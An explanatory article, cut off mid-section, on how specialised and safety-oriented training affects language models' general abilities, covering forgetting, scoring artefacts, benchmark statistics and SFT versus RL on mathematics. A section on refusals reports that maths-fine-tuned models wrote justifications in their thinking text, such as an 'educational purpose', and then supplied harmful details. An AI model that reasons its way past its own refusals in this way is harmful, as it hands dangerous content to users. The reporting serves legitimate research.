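# What specialised and restricted training costs a language model in general ability

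## What narrow training is and how its general cost is measured

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The best-known ones are generalists that can write code, explain a diagnosis and draft a letter. Developers often want something narrower, so they may train a model further on medicine or mathematics, train it to refuse certain requests, or exclude some material, such as instructions for cyberattacks, from its training data. All of these are forms of narrow training, and they may affect the model's performance on everything else. Published results range from no measurable change to the loss of most of an ability, because of differences in both the models and the way the effect was measured.

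### The stages of training

A developer can narrow a model at any stage of its training. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for an open family of models, and its figures give a sense of scale. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a third stage used another 50 or 100 billion to accustom the models to long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and all later training took about 9 days.

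The term mid-training has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers a working definition of it as a phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, intermediate in length, that uses data more specialised than the pretraining corpus but still mixed with general text. Tu, Zhang and colleagues write in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) that its purpose is to improve particular skills while maintaining foundational ones, so developers who use it already have the possible loss of general ability in mind.

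Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate written example answers. Each update raises the probability of the example's next token, given the question and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and updates make the well-rewarded ones more likely. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) defines both methods formally. The main difference is that SFT moves the model towards answers from outside, while RL reweights answers the model could already produce.

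### Three ways to narrow a model

The most familiar kind of narrow training is specialisation, in which a developer takes a general model (the base model) and trains it further on one field (the target domain). Training towards rules or values uses much the same methods, but the examples or rewards teach the model, for example, to refuse dangerous requests or to act on a written set of principles. Developers can also withhold data by removing chosen material before training starts, so that the model never learns from it. This step is called data filtering.

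Transfer is any effect of training on tasks outside the target domain. It can be positive, as when training on mathematics improves reasoning about physics. It can also be negative, making the model worse at things the base model could do, which researchers call forgetting. The capability cost of a kind of training is how much worse it makes the model at general tasks, compared with the same model without that training. When the training is for safety, this cost is called the safety tax, or the alignment tax in older papers.

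"The same model without it" is easier to obtain for fine-tuning than for data filtering. Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights, the network's adjustable numbers, and leaves the old set intact, so anyone who has both can compare them. To measure the effect of data filtering, someone has to pay to train a second model on the unfiltered data.

### Forgetting, real and apparent

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) drew attention to how new training can erase what a neural network learned before, an effect now called catastrophic forgetting. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a demonstration by McCloskey and Cohen in which a small network learned sums that involve adding one, then started training on sums that involve adding two. Within five learning trials, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%, and by the fifteenth it got none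 of them right.

Such networks are useful because a single set of weights stores everything they learn, but this also causes forgetting, since an update for a new task changes weights that the old task depends on. French also reports an early study in which Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long networks took to relearn old material. Networks that seemed to have lost everything often recovered it very fast. Later work found that some forgetting is more thorough than this.

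The same ambiguity has come back with language models. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 training steps. To test whether the model had lost the facts, they briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for early copies of the model and to 96% for the copy from the end of training. The retraining half did not contain the answers to the test half, so the model must have kept the facts but lost the habit of applying them to that kind of question.

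Some knowledge is erased rather than hidden, even in experiments with invented biographies, which are much tidier than medicine or law. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on new facts alone. Its recall of some old facts collapsed, partly returned, and then slowly declined for good, so the same run produced both hidden and erased knowledge. A short retraining can distinguish the two, but a single accuracy measurement cannot. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a model trained to reason about mathematics did badly after a later round of unrelated training. Twenty updates on examples that showed the format of reasoning, with almost no mathematics in them, restored nearly all of the lost performance.

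### When only the form of the answer changes

Most benchmarks, the standard tests of language models, consist of questions with known answers, and a program marks each response by finding the answer in the model's text. If narrow training changes how the model writes, the program may miss a correct answer. The model may also stop writing out the working that helped it reach the answer. In both cases the score falls, though the model may still have the knowledge.

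In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) measured how large this effect can be. They fine-tuned three small chat models on 9,600 short question-and-answer pairs, drawn from either engineering documents or recent biomedical articles, and asked each model the same general questions before and after. The table gives the average over the six combinations of model and field.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Change in accuracy (points) | Median length of response, before and after (words) |
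|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | −44.9 | 190 → 20 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics | −28.0 | 242 → 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | difficult reasoning | −36.0 | 122 → 54 |
| HumanEval+ | writing code | −30.5 | 46 → 23 |
| MMLU | academic knowledge | −0.4 | no written response |

Shi and his co-authors scored MMLU, a multiple-choice test, by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the options, so the model did not have to write anything. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of answers that the marking program could not read rose from 6% to 45%.

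Scoring errors don't explain all of this loss. When a prompt asked for a letter to a friend, all in lowercase, one fine-tuned model returned a single sentence that began with a capital. That answer fails the user even if the model's weights still hold the ability to write the letter. MMLU also relies more on recall than the other four tests, so comparing it with them doesn't separate the effect of how the model must answer from the effect of which ability is tested. Still, the measured loss depends heavily on the test, ranging from almost none on MMLU to a collapse on the written tests.

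Unreadable answers are common enough to affect results in other experiments too. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern-matching failed on 1.3% of answers from the largest Gemma 3 model and on 47.4% from a small Llama 3 model. Strong models can also be affected. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a test built on linguistics-olympiad problems, better extraction of answers raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1. The error can even be larger than the effect being studied. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) describes a case in which misread answers lowered a score by about 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the real decline was about 0.27.

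Scoring errors can also favour the specialised model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the marking program treated the last option mentioned as the answer, so models lost marks when they gave the right letter and then explained why the other options were wrong. A terser fine-tuned model avoided this penalty and gained a spurious advantage of 29.8 points. Reporting the share of unreadable answers beside each score makes such faults much easier to spot.

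### Treating both models alike

A single fixed prompt can also favour either the original or the fine-tuned model, because a fine-tuned model has usually adapted to one question format and may do poorly in another. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, fine-tuned models from two families on question-and-answer pairs taken from Korean medical and finance conferences. With one prompt format for all models, fine-tuning appeared to lower multiple-choice scores by 3.1 points. When they gave each model the format that suited it best, the drop was 1.6 points, so about half of the apparent loss came from mismatched formats.

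A comparison can understate the base model's ability. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that credited RL with better reasoning. The replicators found that these papers had substantially underreported the models' scores before RL, and they did not see the improvements when they used proper baselines. The risk is greatest for a model straight out of pretraining, which has learned to continue text plausibly rather than to give correct answers. *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests on such models, discusses a model that continued a question with a wrong option and then explained, as a textbook might, why that option was wrong. A program that reads only the first letter marks this as a failure of reasoning.

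Tests of general ability have to lie outside the target domain and cover more than one kind of ability. Researchers sometimes condense the results into one figure, such as the Transferability Index for mathematics-trained models, which relates gains in other areas to gains in mathematics. Others use KL divergence to measure how far training moved the model's output probabilities, though these can change a lot without the model getting worse.

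### How large a drop has to be

The questions on a benchmark are a sample of all those that could test the same skill, and a different sample would have produced a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the standard error, the typical size of this chance error. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a base model that gets 80% right on a 500-question test, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points.

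Suppose that a fine-tuned version scores 77% on a different set of 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the drop is 3 points, give or take 5. Two equally able models would differ by at least 3 points about one time in four, so this result is only weak evidence that fine-tuning reduced the model's ability.

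Testing both models on the same questions makes the comparison considerably more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, draws an analogy with exams, where a candidate who did better on last year's exam than another did on this year's may have had easier questions. When both models take the same test, the difficulty cancels, and only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the error. Suppose that on a 500-question test the fine-tuned model gets 50 questions wrong that the base model got right, and 35 right that the base model got wrong. The net loss is 15 questions, or 3 points, with a standard error of about 1.8 points, which is still inconclusive. If it instead loses 20 and gains 5, the net loss is the same, but the standard error falls to about 1.0 point and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

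Wang measured more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, a paired difference has about the same standard error as a single score. This corresponds to the 1.8 points in the less favourable case, though the error can be smaller for closely related models. Models also vary in their answers to the same question across attempts, so averaging repeated answers removes more of the noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 problems, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 11 points for an unpaired comparison and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

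Averaging over many tests also reduces chance error, because independent errors partly cancel. The mean of ten tests, each with a standard error of 1.8 points, has a standard error of about 0.6. Ettinger and colleagues pooled scores over clusters of related tasks for this reason. But an average can hide a concentrated loss. If one test falls 30 points and the other nine don't change, the mean falls 3 points, just as it would if all ten had fallen 3.

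Published error bars are often too small. Questions about the same passage are not independent, and when Miller allowed for this on the reading test DROP, he found a standard error three times the naive figure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing which found that typical evaluations understate their standard errors by 40 to 60%. Error bars computed over questions also leave out random variation between training runs. Shin and Kim trained each version twice from different random starting points, and the two runs typically differed by about half a point, which is small but not negligible compared with their 1.6-point drop.

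### Ablations and comparisons between products

An ablation is an experiment that repeats a training run with one ingredient removed and everything else the same. If the two resulting models differ by more than chance allows, the ingredient is the likely cause. Comparing two companies' models does not support that conclusion. If a model built without cybersecurity data scores 3 points below a rival on general tests, the two also differ in size, in the rest of their data, in the length and methods of their training and perhaps in age, and any of these could explain the gap. Better training in other respects could also hide a real loss of ability from leaving out the data. More test questions would measure the gap more precisely but would not identify its cause.

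Cost explains why the weaker comparison is so common. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that their larger model took about $2.75 million of processor time, and a full-scale ablation of the pretraining data would mean spending most of that again. Ablations of fine-tuning are far cheaper. The best of them add a control model that receives the same amount of further training on general data, which separates the ability lost to specialising from the ability lost to any further training.

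Even an ablation can change more than its designer intended. Shin and Kim built four versions of their question-and-answer collection from the same 40 conference sessions by switching two processing stages on and off. One stage, which rewrote the transcripts, lowered the accuracy of models that consulted the collection by 6.1 points. But it also changed nearly all the questions the pipeline generated, leaving only 1.3% in common with the original version, so Shin and Kim could not tell what caused the drop. Similarly, if a developer filters out a tenth of a corpus without replacing it and the model gets worse, the cause may be the missing subject or just the smaller quantity of text.

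## Mathematics: reasoning models tested outside mathematics

Mathematics is a convenient field for specialised training because a program can check a model's final answer against the known one. This makes it easy to reward correct answers in RL and to discard wrong solutions before SFT. Many models specialised in mathematics are reasoning models, which write out long working (the thinking text, or chain of thought) before they answer. Research groups disagree about whether training on mathematics helps or harms a model outside mathematics, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they scored the answers and how long they trained the models.

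### An audit of open models

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on twelve benchmarks. The mathematics benchmarks are MATH-500, OlympiadBench and the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. The other reasoning benchmarks cover graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), programming (LiveCodeBench), planning (ACPBench) and exams for healthcare specialists (HeadQA). The non-reasoning benchmarks cover answering questions about a passage (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following checkable instructions (IFEval) and recognising invented facts (HaluEval).

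The main comparison covers nine SFT models and six RL models. On the non-reasoning tasks, all nine SFT models did worse on average than the models they came from, while five of the six RL models did better. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, fell from 83.8 to 59.8 on IFEval and from 52.1 to 25.5 on HaluEval, so RL does not always prevent forgetting.

The audit has a serious confound. Seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, which had already learned to follow requests, while all six RL models started from models that had only been pretrained. On IFEval, OpenThinker2-7B (SFT) fell from 80.0 to 47.7, while SimpleRL-7B (RL) rose from 47.4 to 48.4. Their final scores were almost the same, but SimpleRL-7B had much less instruction-following ability to lose.

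### The same problems, learned by imitation and by reward

For a fairer test, Huan and colleagues trained one model in several ways, using only 47,000 mathematics problems. The model was Qwen3-14B-Base, Alibaba's pretrained model with 14 billion parameters. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, solved the problems, and they kept only the solutions with correct final answers. Qwen3-32B can work with or without thinking text, so they trained one SFT model on each kind of solution. For RL, the model made 16 attempts at each problem and earned a reward for each correct final answer.

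| Test | Base model | SFT, "think" | SFT, "no-think" | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
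| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The RL model improved on all twelve tests. The "think" SFT model learned nearly as much contest mathematics, but its average on the non-reasoning tasks fell from 45.7 to 21.1, while the RL model's rose to 53.2. On the other reasoning tasks, the gap between the two models was smaller than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average of 60.0 for the RL model, but the model's four scores average 51.0, compared with 45.3 for the "think" model.

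### What the Transferability Index measures

Huan and colleagues summarise such results with a Transferability Index, which is the mean relative gain on a group of tasks outside mathematics, divided by the mean relative gain on the mathematics tasks and multiplied by 100. The relative gain on a benchmark is the change in score divided by the base model's score. A positive index means that the model improved outside mathematics too.

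The RL model's relative gains in mathematics are 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, with a mean of 176%. Its gains on the non-reasoning tasks are 182% for CoQA, 9% for MC-TACO, 1% for IFEval and 14% for HaluEval, with a mean of 52%. The published index of +29.3 is the second mean as a percentage of the first. Most of it comes from CoQA, where the base model scored only 10, so a gain of 18 points counts as 182%. Without CoQA, the index is about +4.6.

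ACPBench distorts the index for the other reasoning tasks in the same way. Calculated from the scores in the table, the index is 83.9 for the RL model and 85.7 for the "think" SFT model, which would put SFT slightly ahead. The paper prints 79.6 and 68.6. Without ACPBench, the index is +15.0 for the RL model and −0.5 for the SFT model.

A small gain in mathematics can also inflate the index, since that gain is the denominator. The "no-think" SFT model has a non-reasoning index of −250, against −41 for the "think" model, even though its mean relative loss was smaller (45% against 65%). Its index is larger because it gained only 18% in mathematics, while the "think" model gained 157%. In the audit, LIMO-32B (SFT) and DAPO-Qwen-32B (RL) have almost the same index, −6.7 and −6.8, although their mean relative losses were about 8% and 32%, because DAPO-Qwen-32B gained far more in mathematics. The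 sign of the index is usable, but its size does not reliably show how much a model forgot.

### A second comparison, on two model families

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with nearly the same mathematics problems. They used Qwen3-14B-Base again and added Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google. They trained each model either by RL on 48,000 problems or by SFT on 40,000 solutions from Qwen3-32B. The table shows some of their results.

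| Test | Qwen base | Qwen SFT | Qwen RL | Gemma before | Gemma SFT | Gemma RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| MATH-500 | 75.5 | 87.7 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| HeadQA | 36.1 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 39.2 | 34.3 | 38.7 |
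| ToolUse | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| Science | 42.2 | 0.0 | 46.4 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 32.5 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 1.6 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 1.6 | 78.6 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 66.7 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 60.2 |
| WildGuardTest (refusals) | 74.0 | 24.5 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 48.9 | 75.9 |

This time, RL left the Qwen model 6.6 points lower on IFEval and 8.2 points lower on ToolUse, which requires a precisely formatted call to an outside program. IFEval has 541 prompts, so its standard error is about 2 points, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. Variation between training runs is a more likely explanation, because Huan and colleagues' RL run, which used the same base model and a similar recipe, gained 0.8 points on IFEval.

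After RL, the two families' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the fourteen tests outside mathematics. ToolUse fell for Qwen and rose for Gemma, while GPQA-Diamond, ACPBench and Science did the reverse. This is good evidence that a result from one model need not hold for another, but it doesn't isolate the effect of model family. The Qwen model had only been through pretraining, so RL could also teach it to answer in the expected way, which the Gemma model could already do.

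The amount of mathematics learned also differs. The Qwen model reached 63.0 on AIME 2024 with SFT but only 33.1 with RL, so RL may have caused less forgetting partly because it changed the model less overall. Huan's RL run reached 55.7, slightly more than its SFT counterpart, so that experiment better compares the two methods at similar mathematical skill. For Gemma, SFT barely changed the MATH-500 score and worsened results on all fourteen tests outside mathematics.

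### How much of the loss is answer format

Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.7 on ACPBench in the first comparison and 54.3 in the second. After RL, it scored 65.4 and 66.1. Since the scores after training are nearly the same but the base scores differ by 44 points, most of the gain in the earlier paper probably comes from how Huan and colleagues tested the base model. They used only the multiple-choice questions, which may account for some of the difference.

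The scores of exactly 0.0 are also suspicious. In HaluEval, a model must say "Yes" or "No" to whether an answer contains invented information, so guessing would get about half the questions right. A score of 0.0 almost certainly means the marking program found no usable answers. Even the Qwen base model's score of 35.8 is below chance.

Huan's appendix also reports scores for the finished Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba trained for general use and which can answer with its thinking text switched on or off. With thinking off, it scored 90.5 on IFEval, 70.7 on HaluEval and 44.1 on CoQA. With thinking on, the same weights scored 42.9, 5.5 and 2.6, almost the same as the "think" SFT model (42.3, 2.3 and 1.7). The SFT model's apparent collapse on these three tests may therefore largely result from how they score a Qwen model that thinks before answering. Thinking text can't fully explain the low scores,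 though, because the "no-think" SFT model did equally badly on IFEval and HaluEval after training on solutions that contained none.

Length limits could also lower scores. Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens on most tests but only 4,096 on ToolUse, Science and the refusal tests. Their SFT solutions could run to 16,384 tokens, so an SFT model might have been cut off before it finished its working. The HaluEval score was 0.0 even with the longer limit.

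HeadQA and MC-TACO avoid most of these problems in Cheng's experiment, because the model does not have to write an answer. The Qwen SFT model did not score lower on either. The Gemma SFT model lost 4.9 points on HeadQA and 9.1 on MC-TACO. These losses are much smaller than those on the written tests, but they are hard to attribute to answer format. MC-TACO is the weaker evidence, because the Qwen base model scored 67.7 on it in one paper and 50.0 in the other.

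Cheng and colleagues describe one failure of each kind after RL. Asked for facts about axolotls, the Qwen model produced the correct tool call, but then wrote a request for the tool's output, simulated further interaction and repeated the call. The marker counted this as wrong, though software that stopped the model after the first call would have received the correct call. On HaluEval, the background text dated *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844–1846, but the model still accepted the claim that the magazine *First for Women* had started first. Its one-word answer was valid in form, so the error was one of judgement. Two examples don't show how common each kind of failure is.

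Some format failures would matter to any user. Huan and colleagues asked their models to repeat a request word for word and then write the resignation email it asked for, with a title in double angle brackets. The RL model wrote the email, but the SFT model produced more than 3,000 tokens of repetitive deliberation about the instructions and never wrote it.

### Longer training and better solutions

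Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to the idea that SFT on mathematics damages general ability, in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They first trained Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass over 20,480 correct solutions with long thinking text, and saw much the same pattern as Huan: large gains in mathematics, small gains on some other tasks, and losses on IFEval and on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers. They then trained for eight passes, and scores on several tests outside mathematics fell early but recovered and finished above the base model's.

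| Test | Base model | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 55.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.1 | 63.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8 | 74.4 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| HaluEval | 54.7 | 72.8 |

Responses grew much longer early in training, as scores fell, and shortened as scores recovered. In the early phase, the model often explored unproductive paths. Training of the earlier SFT models may have stopped in that phase. Counting repeats, Huan's model was trained on about 70,000 solutions and Cheng's on about 60,000, compared with 164,000 here. Repetition mattered as well as the number of updates. With 640 updates in both cases, eight passes over 2,500 solutions gave better results on eight of nine tests than one pass over 20,000.

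Ren and colleagues also removed the thinking text before scoring IFEval. The model trained with one pass and 640 updates then scored 59.8, which is 4.4 points below the base model, while Huan's "think" model had lost 27 points. The comparison is rough because the training differed as well as the scoring. But it suggests that a short SFT run does some harm to instruction following, and that the published 27-point drop greatly overstates that harm.

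The recovery depends on the model and the data. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters made little or no progress on any test, even in mathematics, and InternLM2.5-20B still finished 4.2 points down on IFEval. When Ren's group kept the same questions but replaced the solutions with short human-written ones of mixed quality, Qwen3-14B fell to 20.4 on LiveCodeBench and 52.8 on IFEval, and even lost 3 points on MATH-500. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure, in which fine-tuning a small Llama model on ordinary problem–solution pairs lowered its MATH-500 score from 30.6 to 23.4. Supervised fine-tuning that fails to improve mathematics is a poor test of how much learning mathematics harms other abilities.

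Even correct thinking text varies in value. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that training without the solutions that branched most often between approaches improved results across benchmarks. The content also need not be advanced. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on long solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and the model gained 14 points on MATH-500, 9 on GPQA-Diamond and 6 on LiveCodeBench, but lost 3 on IFEval. It seems to have learned a way of working, such as checking a result and backing out of a dead end.

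Ren's experiments started from pretrained models, which can gain a lot from almost any training in how to answer. The best resulting mathematics model scored 68.9 on IFEval, well below the 90.5 that Huan measured for Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B with thinking off. The experiments show that SFT on mathematics can add general ability to a pretrained model. But the losses in Huan's audit and in Cheng's Gemma model suggest that a finished assistant would often lose some ability from the same training.

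### Whether the gains come from mathematics

Most of RL's gains outside mathematics also came from training raw pretrained models, which raises a similar doubt about them. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 competition problems. Its score on HumanEval, the coding test, rose from 58.5 to 82.9, although the problems included almost no programming. Its GPQA-Diamond score stayed at 43.4.

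They then repeated the training with 5,000 everyday chat prompts. They replaced answer checking with a reward model, a second network that scores whole responses by how highly people are likely to rate them. The chat-trained model reached 82.3 on HumanEval and 79.2 on MATH-500, against 79.8 for the mathematics-trained one. So most of the apparent transfer from mathematics to code did not require mathematics. The choice of training mattered far more for conversation. On AlpacaEval, the win rate rose from 4.3% to 29.9% with mathematics and to 61.2% with chat. Mathematics training therefore did not reduce the base model's conversational ability, but it improved that ability much less than the same effort spent on chat.

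These gains reflect better reasoning as well as tidier answers. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on MATH-500 and found that mathematics RL cut the share of answers with reasoning errors from 26.6% to 19.6%, and the share with correct reasoning in an unreadable format from 1.8% to 0.6%. Other base models can gain far more from format alone. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes one that scored 13% on MATH-500, largely because it ignored the required answer template. SFT on a different kind of mathematical task taught it to use the template and raised its score to 55%.

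Other RL experiments mostly show that training on mathematics does little damage in other fields and some good. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses guaranteed lower bounds on accuracy to compare models that were each trained in one of four fields. Nine of the twelve pairings of a trained model with another field improved on the base model, and training on mathematics helped other fields most. Mathematics was also the hardest field to improve through training in another, and training on database queries lowered mathematics results by 4 points. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compares RL and SFT when models are trained only on mathematics. RL kept a more even mix of skills than SFT, but the gains outside mathematics were limited.

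### One attempt or a thousand

All these scores describe a model's typical answer. A model's typical answers could improve while it loses the ability to solve some problems it used to get right occasionally. Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts, can show such a loss. Cheng and colleagues estimated it from 1,024 responses to each question.

| Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 1,024 attempts | BoxNet, 1 attempt | BoxNet, 1,024 attempts |
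|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 73.0 | 97.8 | 3.8 | 34.0 |
| After mathematics RL | 87.1 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 51.0 |

On MATH-500, RL raised the score for a single attempt by 14 points, but with 256 or more attempts the base model scored slightly higher. On BoxNet, a Reasoning Gym task, RL raised the score at every number of attempts. The base model rarely succeeded on BoxNet, so RL could make many rare successes more common. On MATH-500, the base model could already solve nearly everything given enough attempts, so RL had more room to lower the score than to raise it. Cheng and colleagues attribute both results to a shift in which solution strategies the model favours.

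The losses are small and uncertain. The 1.2 points on MATH-500 amount to six problems out of 500. On AIME 2024, coverage fell from 27 to 25 of the 30 questions because the RL model never solved two questions that the base model had solved in 1,024 attempts, one of them three times and the other once. On AIME 2025, coverage rose from 23 to 25. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from chance. On a multiple-choice test such as GPQA-Diamond, where the base model reached 100%, a thousand random guesses per question would include every right answer.

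A loss of this kind, if real, matters when software generates many candidate answers and can check which is right, as with programs that must pass a test. It would seldom affect someone who asks a question once. On CodeContests, a set of 377 competitive programming problems, RL on mathematics alone raised the Qwen model's single-attempt accuracy from 19.7% to 25.8% and barely changed the number of problems solved within 1,024 attempts (238 before, 240 after). Adding 5,000 coding problems to the RL data raised single-attempt accuracy to 31.6% but cut the number solved within 1,024 attempts to 228.

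### Refusals of harmful requests

Training on mathematics can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. On WildGuardTest, which measures such refusals, Cheng's Qwen model fell from 74.0 to 24.5 after SFT, but only to 66.3 after RL. The Gemma model fell from 77.1 to 48.9 after SFT and by only about a point after RL. The SFT figures could exaggerate the change, because responses were limited to 4,096 tokens and one that is cut off mid-working may contain no refusal.

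Ren and colleagues provide firmer evidence of the direction of the effect. They gave three models 300 harmful requests and judged only the text after the thinking. The share of seriously harmful answers rose substantially in all three models after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics with long thinking text. It rose much less after training on the same questions and final solutions without the thinking text, so the mathematical content was not the main cause.

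In the cases examined, the trained model began with a warning, then wrote a justification in its thinking text (for instance, that the request served an educational purpose) and gave harmful details. An automatic detector found such justifications in 67% of responses after training with thinking text, in 31% after training without it and in 6% of the base model's responses. Because the detector counts set phrases, longer responses are more likely to trigger it. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same kind of reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematics.

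Models that refuse less after fine-tuning may still represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, made with five harmless datasets. A simple classifier fitted to each original model's internal states could still separate harmful from harmless requests in every fine-tuned version, including those that complied with most of the harmful ones.

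## Why some training methods forget less than others

Models trained on the same mathematics problems usually lost more ability in other fields when they learned by imitation (SFT) than when they learned by reward (RL). The leading explanation is that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's output distribution (the probabilities it assigns to possible answers), and that RL moves it less than SFT because RL learns from answers the model itself produced. If this is right, SFT isn't harmful in itself, and any method that teaches the new task while keeping the model's output distribution close to the base model's should cause little forgetting. Both claims hold in many experiments, but neither holds in all.

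### Measuring how far a model has moved

Researchers usually measure the distance with KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same possible answers y, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y) / Q(y)).

The KL divergence between distributions P and Q is the average, over answers drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each answer is under P as under Q. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value, so the direction has to be stated.

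Suppose a base model uses three strategies, A, B and C, and only B and C solve the new task. Reinforcement learning trains the model to stop using A but keeps its relative preference between B and C. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher that always uses C also trains the model away from B, even though B works.

| Model | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C | KL(new‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
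| After RL | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| After SFT | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.61 |

After RL, both remaining strategies are twice as likely as before, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. After SFT, C is five times as likely, which gives ln 5, or 1.61. Both models now always choose a strategy that solves the new task. If another task needs B, the RL model has improved at it and the SFT model can no longer do it. If the task needs C, the SFT model does better. If it needs A, neither model can do it any longer.

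KL(base‖new), the divergence in the other direction, is infinite for both trained models because they never use A, which the base model uses half the time. Real language models don't assign a probability of exactly zero. If each discarded strategy kept a probability of 0.001, KL(base‖new) would be 2.76 after RL and 4.50 after SFT. This divergence is large mainly when the new model abandons what the base model often did, while KL(new‖base) is large mainly when the new model does what the base model rarely did.

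### The link between distance and forgetting

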